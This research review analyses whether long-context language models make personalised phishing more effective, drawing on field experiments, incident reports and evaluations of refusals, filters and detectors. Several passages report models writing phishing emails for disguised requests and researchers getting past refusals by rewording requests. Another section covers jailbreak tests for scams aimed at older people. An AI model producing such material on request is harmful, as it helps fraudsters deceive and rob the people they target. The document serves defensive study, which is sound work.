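Newer and larger models did not tend to score higher. With the innocent pretexts, the estimated average for usable material ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for a version of Llama with only 8 billion parameters that had been trained not to refuse. The main conclusion of the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, is that current text models give fraudsters only limited practical help. The summary also reports that safety training, rather than capability, determines the risk.

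The finding about capability is too strong as a general claim. A capable model that refuses gets a low score, so the tests can't show how much it would help a criminal who got past the refusals. The tests also didn't vary context length or try the resulting messages on anyone. But they suggest that, for many models, refusals are a bigger constraint than ability. Refusals may be a weaker obstacle for single emails, since GPT-4 wrote the phishing email for 82% of the 1,750 disguised requests that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tried.

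Cost is another obstacle. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate, and draft replies after pasting in the latest messages or the whole chat with the victim. Pasting in the whole chat is a real criminal use of longer context. But insiders said the scams weren't fully automated because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

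Long context makes the cost problem worse, because providers charge by the token. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues quote GPT-4o prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, one of their emails with GPT-4's average token counts would cost about 1.2 cents, while reading a million tokens about one target would cost $10. An attacker might pay that to reach a company's finance director, but probably not for each of a million strangers.

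### Reports of real attacks

Criminals and spies use language models for phishing. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies, cites an industry estimate that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use. It also cites more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. The review sorts attack methods into nine groups according to what the attacker controls. Two of these are the context and the information about the target, but context length isn't one of the groups.

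The February 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes several state-backed groups that used Google's model Gemini. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. A North Korean group, which poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to profile valuable targets and research job roles and salaries. Google also describes "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation before the attack. Google says models help attackers research faster, do less manual work and write better, including when they aren't native speakers. It had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

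Later reports describe more automation. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers' "industrial-scale application" of generative models. According to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*, attackers had models map a company's hierarchy and outside relationships and identify employees to target. By November, Google saw attackers moving from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents. The Russian group in Anthropic's September report had automated most of its phishing. Its AI workflows registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. A human stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. Anthropic assesses such cases by how much AI adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth.

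Neither Google's February account of phishing nor Anthropic's account of the Russian group attributes any effect to long context. Both companies can examine how attackers use their models, so they might have noticed one. But they weren't looking for it, so this is only weak evidence that there is no effect. Incident reports in general are even less help because, as Mai and colleagues point out, they rarely specify which model the attackers used.

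### Fluency, cost and automation

Models could have made phishing more effective without using long context at all. They write fluently in many languages, cost little, and do in seconds what used to take a person hours. These advantages are enough to explain most of the results so far. In *Engineered Persuasion*, participants said they would open the link in nearly a third of the emails that contained no personal information beyond their employer. In the social media study, the models needed only about a page of input. The program in the romance study may have done well largely because it was attentive. Volunteers sent it 70–80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener".

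A direct test would compare two models that write equally well but differ in how well they use distant text, giving both the same large file about each target. If the model that used context better wrote more convincing messages, fluency and cost couldn't explain the difference. None of these studies made that comparison.

Automation is more closely tied to long context. An agent that researches a target may read dozens of web pages and emails, and much of this stays in its context while it works. If it loses track of what it read earlier, it may confuse two people with the same name or contradict its own cover story. Better use of long context could therefore make automated phishing more reliable, even when the final email contains only two facts about its recipient. This claim is more modest than the one about convincing text and fits the reports from late 2026 better, though they don't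 provide evidence for it either.

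## Whether more information about a target brings more clicks

In the survey by Francia and colleagues, phishing emails became more convincing as the model got more facts about the target. However, only field experiments measure actual clicks. In the largest field experiment so far, personalised emails got more clicks than generic ones, but people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as people with shorter ones.

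### A field experiment at a German university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig as part of the university's regular phishing training. A week beforehand, an email announced the training to all employees and linked to advice on spotting phishing. Employees were supposed to delete suspicious emails and not click on any links. Each person then received one test email at an unannounced time during a two-week period. Anyone who clicked reached a page that explained the exercise.

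The researchers searched the web for every employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. They personalised the emails with small language models running on their own hardware. A 3-billion-parameter model extracted information about the person from each of the top five web pages. A 14-billion-parameter model summarised these extracts in a target profile. Another model of that size picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the email. Most emails concerned university matters, such as conferences, seminars and offers to collaborate. Before sending the emails, the researchers read them all and removed four with inappropriate content.

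For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote emails by hand to 100 randomly chosen people with public information, spending five minutes reading web pages about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone without public information received one of two generic emails, as did 600 randomly chosen people with public information, who served as controls. One was a request to change a password, written by hand, and the other was an invitation to a staff survey, written by GPT-4o.

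| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's 10.0% click rate for the emails that models personalised is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. Its other three rates are shares of the emails delivered. On that basis, the rate for the personalised emails is 10.4%, a difference too small to matter.

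The rate for the handwritten emails is much less certain. With 24 clicks from 99 emails, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 34%. Even 17% is well above 10.4%, so the human writer clearly did better than the models. But one expert wrote all these emails, and another writer might have done better or worse.

### How much personalisation added

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by language models almost triples the click rate. Counting the 99 handwritten emails as personalised gives their exact figure, 2.74. The estimated increase is probably too high, because most people who received a generic email had no public information about them, and such people generally seem to click less. They clicked 3.6% of the generic emails delivered to them, while the controls, who did have public information, clicked 5.9% of theirs.

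One possible reason is that more of the accounts without public information were dormant. Delivery failed for 17% of the generic emails sent to these accounts, compared with 9% of those sent to the controls.

In the fairer comparison, limited to people for whom only public information was available, the personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5). They got 2.1 times as many clicks as the password email, but only 1.5 times as many as the survey invitation.

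The choice of generic email therefore matters a lot, and the experiment used only two. In two other tests the university had run in 2024, generic emails about passwords got click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. The personalised emails also differed from the generic ones in subject. A conference invitation may be more tempting than a request to change a password, even if it contains nothing personal. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to send some people an untailored conference invitation.

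BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an article from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the true effect is probably larger because the models were simple and the employees had been trained and warned in advance. People would probably have clicked more without the warning, but it isn't clear that personalisation would have made a bigger difference. If the warning mainly helped people recognise generic phishing, it would have made the personalised emails look more effective by comparison.

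Producing personalised emails for all 4,010 people cost about $120, including $20 for web searches, or 3 cents per email. It took about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 45 seconds per email, compared with seven minutes for the expert. Given the click rates, each click took roughly half an hour of an expert's time or seven to eight minutes of computing. A criminal would therefore have good reason to use the models even though their emails were less convincing.

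### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues also sorted the people with public information by profile length into three groups of about equal size. The controls came in equal numbers from all three groups. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails and combines the results for the two generic emails.

| Length of profile | Clicks on personalised emails | Clicks on generic emails |
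|---|---|---|
| Up to 476 tokens | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| 477 to 656 tokens | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| More than 656 tokens | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

People with short profiles clicked on personalised emails more than twice as often as on generic ones. For people with long profiles, personalisation made almost no difference. If more information made phishing more convincing, we would expect personalisation to have a larger effect on people with long profiles.

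None of the profiles required long context. By Google's conversion, 476 tokens are at most about 380 words, so the people who clicked most often received emails based on less than a page of text. The researchers cut off each web page at 4,096 tokens, which was enough for 97% of the pages, and the model read the pages one at a time. Even the small model that Shah and colleagues trained could process that many tokens at once.

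The researchers were surprised by the low click rate for long profiles and tried to explain it by using three measures to compare texts from different stages of the process.

*Token overlap* compares the text extracted from the web with the profile. It uses cosine similarity, which is computed from the number of times each token occurs in the two texts:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

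Here a_i and b_i are the number of times token i occurs in the extracted text and in the profile, respectively. The similarity is 1 if both texts use the same tokens in the same proportions and 0 if they share no tokens. At the 60th percentile, it was 0.40 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones. The wording of long profiles was thus further from the extracted text, either because the model paraphrased more or because it made things up.

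*Information retention* is the share of the profile's tokens that also appear in the email. The median was 0.18 for short and medium profiles and 0.17 for long ones.

*Topical coherence* measures the overlap between the 15 most frequent tokens in the profile and the 15 most frequent in the email, excluding common words such as "the". The score is the number of tokens the lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. The score was 0.1 or less, meaning the lists shared at most two tokens, for 65% of emails based on short profiles, 62% of those based on medium ones and 70% of those based on long ones.

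Czybik and colleagues conclude that the models used facts about the target directly when they had only a few, but paraphrased, dropped details and changed the subject when they had many. This made the emails less personal and less convincing.

The handwritten emails fit this explanation fairly well. The expert worked from the same kind of web pages and got more than twice the click rate, so the pages evidently contained useful facts that the models missed or used badly. However, the expert may also have been better at writing phishing emails.

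### Was drift the cause?

The measurements give the drift explanation only weak support. Token overlap is the only measurement that differs much between the groups, and it concerns the profile, not the email that people saw. The drop in retention from 0.18 to 0.17 seems far too small to halve the click rate. Topical coherence doesn't follow the click rates closely either, since emails based on short profiles scored slightly worse than those based on medium ones but got slightly more clicks.

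Retention is also a poor measure for this purpose, because an email has room for only a limited amount of a long profile. At the median rates, an email would include 72 tokens of a 400-token profile and 136 tokens of an 800-token profile. By this count, the emails based on long profiles contained more material from the profile.

A better test would check whether the emails that drifted most got the fewest clicks. Czybik and colleagues don't report this, and may not have been able to, because the university's staff council required them to record clicks anonymously. They also asked people who clicked to fill in a survey about the email, but only 19 completed it.

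The length of a profile also isn't the same as the amount of public information about a person. A model wrote the profiles, and it could write a long one because it had found many facts, because it padded the text, or because it mixed up people with similar names, which the researchers noticed happening occasionally. Low token overlap would be expected in all three cases. If the long profiles contained more errors, the emails may have failed because the information was wrong, not because there was too much of it. The researchers consider profile quality the main weakness of their method. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles.

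The people in the three groups may also have differed, since profile lengths were not assigned at random. Employees with long profiles were probably more often professors or other established researchers, who may be more careful with email.

The controls were included to check for such differences, and they showed no significant trend. But the check was weak because only 32 controls clicked. Based on their results, people with long profiles could be anywhere from a little under half as likely to almost twice as likely as the others to click on a generic email. A difference in general caution could therefore be just large enough to explain the whole drop.

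The controls also couldn't detect caution about just one kind of email. Established researchers get many unsolicited, often dubious invitations to conferences and collaborations. They might ignore another one, however well it matched their work, and still fall for a request to change their password. This is speculation, since the study had no data on people's jobs or habits, but it would produce the pattern in the table.

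If drift was the cause, the result probably reflects the limits of small models more than the effect of added information. Some current models score above 90% on demanding memory tests with 128,000 tokens, so a current model should have little trouble with a profile of 700 tokens. Emails based on long profiles would then become more convincing as models improved, which would partly support Shah and colleagues. But the improvement would be in using about a page of text, which most models could already fit in their context in 2019.

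### Higher click rates in a smaller trial

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) used more capable models and got much higher click rates. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
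| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

In the two AI groups, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person and compiled a profile, usually from two to five sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the email. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient, while 4% described the wrong person.

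These rates are about five times the 10.4% from Braunschweig, but the recipients differed as well as the models. The participants had signed up for a study in return for a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. They had stated their university and field, and the researchers had told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", so an email about their field was what they expected. The employees in Braunschweig hadn't signed up for anything and had recently received a warning about phishing. There is no way to tell how much of the gap is due to the models.

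Some participants may not have seen their emails. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, either by claiming their gift card or donation within a week or by clicking the link. The click rate among people who read their email could therefore be even higher.

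Comparisons within the trial are safer, but the most striking one, between click rates of 12% and 54%, doesn't isolate the effect of personal information. The control email was a reworked spam message about a research workshop that charged a fee. The other emails were better written and made more attractive offers, so they would probably have got more clicks even without personal details.

The experts' email is more useful evidence on this question. The researchers wrote a single text inviting students from any discipline to apply for research positions, and sent it to everyone in the group with nothing about the individual recipient beyond a name. It got the same click rate as emails for which a model had researched each person's projects, interests and colleagues, so knowing that the recipients belonged to a university was apparently enough to achieve that rate.

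This may be partly luck. In a group of about 25, an observed rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 71%. A formatting error also made the link cover a whole block of text instead of a few words in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of the 11 people who received this version clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the correct one. If the error increased clicks, for instance by making the link more noticeable, the tailored emails were actually better than the shared one, but the numbers are too small to tell whether it did.

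Heiding and colleagues expect that a shared email would do worse with a more varied audience, which seems likely because an offer of research positions wouldn't appeal to most people at a company. Participants also noticed the personal details. About 40% of those in the AI groups who explained their reaction said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

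As in Braunschweig, the strongest argument for using AI was cost. The researchers took an average of 34 minutes per target when they gathered the information and wrote the emails by hand for four people. The AI emails cost about four cents each. In their economic model, the fully automated version was more profitable than the one with human corrections, because the corrections raised the click rate by only two percentage points, too little to justify several minutes of someone's time. The profit estimates are rough, since they rely on marketing data to guess how often a click leads to a payment.

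### When more information helps

The Utrecht University thesis *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions* also found little support for the idea that more personal detail is better. In a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm, emails personalised by GPT-4o or the smaller, less capable GPT-4o-mini got more clicks than generic emails had in earlier campaigns. But emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that very personal emails may sometimes arouse suspicion. It found no significant difference between the two models.

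Studies that controlled how much the writer knew give the idea more support. Francia and colleagues describe an earlier study, SpearSim, in which people given more information about a target deceived more recipients than people given very little. The modest rise in convincingness in their own survey also supports the idea.

The survey also found that, among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of information to 28% at the highest, while more would just delete it. Click rates don't measure this drop, but it could matter almost as much to an organisation as the clicks, because a single report can warn everyone else.

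These results don't necessarily contradict the field experiments. Survey participants supplied the facts about themselves, so the facts were presumably correct, and the model was told to use all of them. In Braunschweig, the models had to find facts on web pages, decide which ones mattered and work them into an email, and they could fail at any step. A few correct, well-chosen facts probably make an email somewhat more effective, while more unsorted material probably helps only if the model can find such facts in it. Better use of long context should make finding them easier, but none of these studies tested that.

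### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly vary how much information the model gets about each recipient and then compare clicks. Every recipient would need to have a large amount of text about them. Researchers would randomly assign each person a generic email, one based on a few hundred words of that text, or one based on all of it, which might run to 100,000 tokens or more. The groups would then be alike on average, so wary professors, for example, would be no more common in the group whose emails used the full text. In Braunschweig, by contrast, the length of a person's profile depended on what was online about them and what the model produced from it.

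All the emails should have the same sender, subject and approximate length. The generic email should be just as fluent as the others and make the same offer, so that personal detail is the only difference.

The experiment would need to give the same files to a current model that can read a whole file at once and to an equally fluent model that uses distant text less reliably. Before sending the emails, the researchers should count the correct and incorrect facts in each one. This would show whether a model makes more errors when it has more to read, and whether emails with more errors get fewer clicks.

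A smaller effect would take more recipients to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the click rate from 10% to 15%, a study would need about 700 people in each group. For an increase from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 in each group, which is more than the total number of people who received model-personalised emails in Braunschweig. The larger number may be more realistic, since extra detail had a modest effect in the survey.

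The results could separate explanations that the existing studies leave tangled together:

- If clicks stopped increasing after a few hundred words, long context would add little to a single phishing email.
- If they kept increasing, but only with the model that uses distant text better, Shah and colleagues would have good evidence for their claim.
- If they fell even though the facts were correct, too much personal detail would itself be putting people off, as the Utrecht thesis suggests.

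An experiment testing whether more information about a target brings more clicks would be hard to get approved. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field test would have meant sending highly personalised deceptive messages to real workplaces, which could have harmed participants and their coworkers. In Braunschweig, employees couldn't opt out. The researchers considered this acceptable because the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway and they had checked every personalised email by hand, so the added risk was small. Few people have 100,000 tokens of public text about them, so for most recipients researchers would need private emails or messages. Asking for these would alert people that a test was coming.

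## Measures against personalised phishing

Defenders don't need to know exactly how much long context adds to phishing, because few of their measures depend on it. The argument about phishing has four premises: personalised messages are more convincing, the facts needed to personalise them are scattered over a lot of text, a better long-context model finds and uses more of these facts, and the difficulty of doing this was what held attackers back. The argument also assumes that the attacker has a compliant model, that the message arrives, and that a click does damage. Most countermeasures target one of these three assumptions. Only two, reducing public data and training staff, target the premises.

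### At the model

A company that hosts a model can stop a request at three points, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). A classifier can block the request before or during generation, the model can refuse, or a filter can hold back the finished answer. These measures keep an attacker from using the model's ability to find facts in a long file, but they don't reduce that ability.

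How often models refuse harmful requests depends a lot on the model and the request. Refusal rates for six recent models ranged from 59.7% to 98.4% on collections of harmful requests that were not specific to phishing. Requests for phishing emails are harder to refuse because they can look like requests for ordinary emails.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested six models with 40 requests each for scam messages aimed at older people. There were ten requests of each of four kinds, some openly criminal and some with no stated criminal purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, complied with at least seven of the ten requests of at least one kind. These samples are small, and the four companies have since released newer models. But an attacker can try several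 models and use the most compliant one, so the model that refuses least matters more than the average.

Heiding and colleagues had the same problem while preparing their field trial. Most models refused to write an email if the request called it phishing, but rewording the request was usually enough. The researchers point out that a good phishing email and a legitimate one may differ only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also block honest users. The models never refused to research the targets, which is a concern because long context should help most with gathering and combining facts.

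Providers can give their filters more specific instructions. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested three small safety models on 1,750 requests for personalised phishing. With their standard instructions, the filters caught 0%, 12.1% and 19.2% of the requests. After the researchers added a description of the warning signs and three examples, the same filters caught 92.7%, 84.3% and 96.0%. The low initial rates were apparently due to the instructions rather than the filters' ability. However, the researchers reported these rates only for malicious requests. Some of the warning signs, such as imitating a person's writing style, also occur in honest requests, so the filters may block some of those too. On a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 turned down 23.6%, and the input classifier accounted for about three quarters of these refusals.

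A provider can also watch what an account does over time. A single email to a conference speaker looks innocent, but monitoring can reveal that the same account has researched 500 people and written to each under a different invented name. Chen and colleagues note that a service with access to the whole interaction can spot intentions that emerge only over several turns, and can act before anything is sent. Only three of the 18 defences in their review work at this stage. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, which shows that monitoring catches some attackers, though nobody knows what share. Such monitoring is currently voluntary and varies between companies, so Heiding and Lermen want the law to require it, possibly with liability for losses.

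### Models that run locally

All these controls work only if the attacker uses a model on a provider's servers. In the Braunschweig field experiment, Czybik and colleagues played an attacker who avoids hosted services to stay hidden. They ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own hardware, so no provider could refuse a request, log it or suspend an account.

Open-weight models can still refuse, but their refusals vary even more. Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026), in *GuardPhish*, ran eight of them offline and gave each 200 requests for phishing emails. Llama 3.1 8B answered 4% and Vicuna 13B answered 99%. Recognising phishing also didn't reliably lead to refusing it. When asked to label requests, Gemma 2 27B missed only about 1% of those that sought phishing material. When asked to carry them out, it wrote a usable phishing email 45.5% of the time. (The labels came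 from a vote among five models that included Gemma, which flatters the first figure a little.)

Mishra and colleagues propose putting a small classifier in front of the model, and their best one sorted requests with 98.3% accuracy. This would suit a company that runs an open-weight model for its own staff, but a criminal running such a model would leave the classifier out.

Model-level controls do little against phishing that needs only a page of text about the target. They may do more against attacks that require a model to read hundreds of thousands of tokens reliably, because the best models for this are hosted. If Shah and colleagues are right about long context, providers could still hinder these newer attacks, at least until open-weight models catch up.

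### At the mailbox

Filtering tries to stop the message from arriving and leaves all four premises unchanged. The two best-known results look contradictory. In Braunschweig, the university's commercial filter flagged 1 of 3,949 test messages. In the final version of their study, Heiding and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, with no false positives.

Czybik and colleagues had put their sending server on the spam filter's whitelist so that the emails would reach employees. Their result therefore doesn't show that language models are a thousand times better at evading detection. They take it as a sign that well-written phishing is hard to detect, which may be true, but a filter set to trust the sender is a weak test of that.

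Claude's task was much easier in other ways. Heiding and colleagues asked it directly how suspicious each email was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as detections. It didn't have to let an office's ordinary mail through. It could also see the sender's address, and often gave the sender as its reason for suspicion, so its success doesn't show that the emails could be recognised from their text. Also, 250 of the emails were addressed to invented people.

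Based on calculations from the published figures, Claude missed ten phishing emails, all of them among the 53 ordinary ones from public databases and a researcher's inbox. It caught all 310 spear phishing emails, including nine written by human experts. GPT-4o caught about 26% of the phishing emails in the same set at the same threshold, so detection depended heavily on the model. These tests date from 2024, and current models may do better.

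The claim that Claude had no false positives is weak, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. If Claude wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, it would still flag none in a sample of 18 about one time in twenty. GPT-4o wrongly flagged two of the 18.

Chen and colleagues tested ten other detectors, five from research and five from industry, on public collections of emails. Nine did worse on text written by language models than on text written by people. The collections also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that model-written phishing is harder to catch. A more controlled comparison kept the instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. SecureNet had the best overall score on human-written text but caught 7.4% of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, while XGBoost caught 87.8% of it. A detector's high detection rate against one model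 is therefore a poor predictor of its rate against another.

The detectors also seem to depend on familiar signs of phishing, such as urgent language and requests for a login or information, which a friendly invitation to a seminar need not contain. The messages that only SecureNet caught were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent language than those that the best industrial detector also caught. They were also less likely to include requests for a login or information.

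### False alarms in an office's daily mail

A detector's usefulness depends on how rare phishing is in the mail it checks. Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails a day and 10 of them are personalised phishing. These are round guesses, but the calculation works the same way with others. The share of flagged emails that really are phishing is

$$\frac{d \times b}{d \times b + f \times (1-b)}$$

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate, and b is the base rate, meaning the share of all emails that are phishing (here 0.001).

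*Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) reports tests of GPT-4 on five collections of emails, which give realistic values for d and f. GPT-4 caught 95.8% of the phishing emails, and 96.5% of the emails it flagged were phishing. Together with its overall accuracy, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3%.

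In the office, such a detector would catch nine or ten of the phishing emails. It would also flag 3% of the 9,990 legitimate emails, or about 300. About 3% of the flagged emails would then be phishing, compared with 96.5% in the test, where the detector had the same detection and false-positive rates but phishing made up almost half the mail. The table keeps the detection rate at 95.8% and varies the false-positive rate.

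| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Flagged emails that are phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,500 | 0.6% |
| 3% | 300 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% |

In an office that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, a detector with a false-positive rate of 3% would wrongly flag 300 of them. Checking these at a minute each would take five hours a day. Running the detector would be cheap by comparison. Heiding and colleagues put the price of screening at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, or $30 to $90 a day for this office. If the detector deleted flagged emails automatically, the office would lose those 300 legitimate emails every day.

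An office will want a filter that flags an email only when it is very likely to be phishing, and such a filter lets more well-written phishing through. Showing a warning instead of blocking the email makes each false alarm less harmful, but people who see 30 needless warnings for every useful one will probably stop reading them.

### Reducing public data

Removing public information would weaken the second and third premises, because an attacker can't use facts that aren't available. Czybik and colleagues recommend this, as does BIFOLD in its article on the study. However, the study's results make the advice look doubtful. The employees with the longest profiles clicked on personalised emails only about half as often as the others, so someone who cut a long profile down to a short one would move into a group that clicked more.

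The groups may have differed in other ways, so trimming wouldn't necessarily make anyone more likely to click, but the result doesn't support the idea that it helps. The social media study doesn't support it either, because 10 to 15 posts gave an attacker enough to work with, and deleting half of a hundred posts would still leave 50.

Removing the link between a person's email address and information about them looks more promising. The attack in Braunschweig began with a web search for each email address, and for nearly half of the employees this search found nothing that could be used to personalise the email. A university can hardly hide who works there, as Czybik and colleagues acknowledge, but it may not need to publish everyone's email address next to their biography. An attacker could still search by name, which takes a little more effort and leads to more mix-ups.

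Heiding and colleagues suggest that people first remove information that is useful to attackers but not to themselves. For example, a researcher might keep a list of publications but delete an old post about a holiday. This seems sensible, but they haven't tested whether it lowers click rates. Their experts also did well with a shared email that used little more than the recipients' link to a university, and few people can keep their employer secret.

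### Training

Awareness training aims to teach employees that a stranger can easily know their name, project and coworkers. If they learn this, such details should no longer make an email more convincing.

The evidence for anti-phishing training is mixed. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies that found it effective and three that found little benefit. Heiding and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite earlier research which found that people don't engage with the material, soon forget it, and receive it too rarely, and that the material quickly goes out of date.

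In the Braunschweig experiment, the manually written generic email closely resembled those in the university's 2024 exercises but had a lower click rate. Employees may have learned to recognise that kind of message, though Czybik and colleagues note that holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. The personalised emails had a much higher click rate than the generic one, despite an advance warning. Every employee received that warning, so the experiment can't show how many would have clicked without it.

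Both research groups want training to include personalised examples. Heiding and colleagues would also use a profile of each employee to teach them which attacks they are most likely to fall for. This might work, but the employer would have to compile the same information an attacker would want.

### After the click

The remaining measures are meant to limit the damage when someone clicks. Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Least privilege means each account can reach only what its owner needs. Network segmentation divides a network into parts, so an intruder who takes over one computer can't easily reach the other parts. These measures weaken the assumption that a click does damage, but they don't affect the four premises.

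The economic model of Heiding and colleagues shows how these measures relate to the others. An attacker's expected revenue from one email is

$$p \times q \times m$$

where p is the probability of a click, q is the probability that a click leads to a payment, and m is the size of the payment. For fully automated phishing they use a click rate of 53.8%, a middle estimate of 2.35% for q, and a payment of $136, which gives about $1.72 per email. The cost is about 9 cents if the attacker earns the world's average wage, leaving aside the work of building the system.

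Filters and training lower p, multi-factor authentication lowers q, and the other two mostly lower m. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the revenue. Defenders would have to cut revenue by about 95% before the attack stopped being profitable. At the Braunschweig click rate of 10.4%, revenue would be about 33 cents, and a cut of about three quarters would be enough. No single measure is likely to achieve the 95% cut, although a filter that caught 97% of phishing in a live mailbox would. Several measures together might also achieve it. Both q and m are rough guesses, and the formula doesn't cover spies, who aren't after payments.

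Czybik and colleagues call technical controls the most reliable protection. That is plausible, but neither their experiment nor the trial by Heiding and colleagues tested it, because both ended when the recipient clicked. A known weakness of multi-factor authentication is that attackers can ask for the code too. Several of the scam scenarios that Mishra and colleagues collected from real campaigns involve one-time codes. Hardware security keys avoid this problem because they respond only to the genuine website.

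### If phishing looked exactly like real mail

Suppose models could write phishing emails whose text was indistinguishable from that of legitimate ones. A filter that used only the text would then flag both kinds equally often. In the formula for the office, d would equal f, and the share of flagged emails that were phishing would fall to the base rate, one in a thousand. The filter would do no better than picking emails at random, and training people to look for suspicious wording would not help either.

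Training people to follow a procedure would still help. An employee who confirms every request to change bank details by calling a number already on file doesn't have to judge whether the email is genuine. Account monitoring would also still work, at least for hosted models, because a provider can notice an account generating hundreds of messages to strangers even if each one looks harmless.

Heiding and Lermen favour cryptographic checks of who sent a message, which don't depend on its wording. These work well against an attacker who pretends to write from a colleague's address, but do little against a stranger with a plausible story. The Braunschweig emails came from invented people at domains set up for the exercise, and a check would presumably have confirmed that they came from those domains. For this reason, Heiding and Lermen also propose requiring anyone who registers a domain to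 prove their identity.

Multi-factor authentication, least privilege and network segmentation don't require anyone to recognise an email as phishing, so they would limit the damage equally well however much the attacker's model had read about the victim.

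## How irrelevant text leads a model astray

The other half of the claim by Shah and colleagues is that better use of long context can produce distracted models.

### Distraction and its causes

Distraction can be measured as the accuracy a model loses when its input contains, besides the passages it needs, material that changes none of the correct answers:

$$\text{distraction} = A(\text{needed passages}) - A(\text{needed passages} + \text{added material})$$

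Here A is the share of correct answers. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, plot this difference against input length and call the resulting plot a poisoning curve.

The difference doesn't reveal why the answers got worse, because adding a passage also makes the input longer and may move the needed passage. Suppose the question is again when an office's lease runs out, and the signed lease has the answer. At least four things could cause a worse answer:

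| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Sheer length | 200 blank pages follow the signed lease |
| Unrelated text | Two years of emails about the canteen follow it |
| A hard distractor | An abandoned draft with a different date follows it |
| Position | The emails stay the same, but the lease moves from the start to the middle |

Added text can push the lease into a worse position, but moving the lease without adding text isn't distraction. To separate the causes, an experiment has to vary one and hold the others fixed. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), for example, combines four input lengths with ten positions and four levels of similarity between the distractors and the question.

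Researchers disagree about whether length alone makes models less accurate. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that most models did worse on most tasks even when the added text was only blank space and the needed passage came right before the question. It also hid the added tokens from the model's attention while keeping the other tokens in their places, and accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduces this result but argues that it doesn't hold up against a control with visible filler. It attributes most of the loss in long-context retrieval to rival passages, whose number grows with the input.

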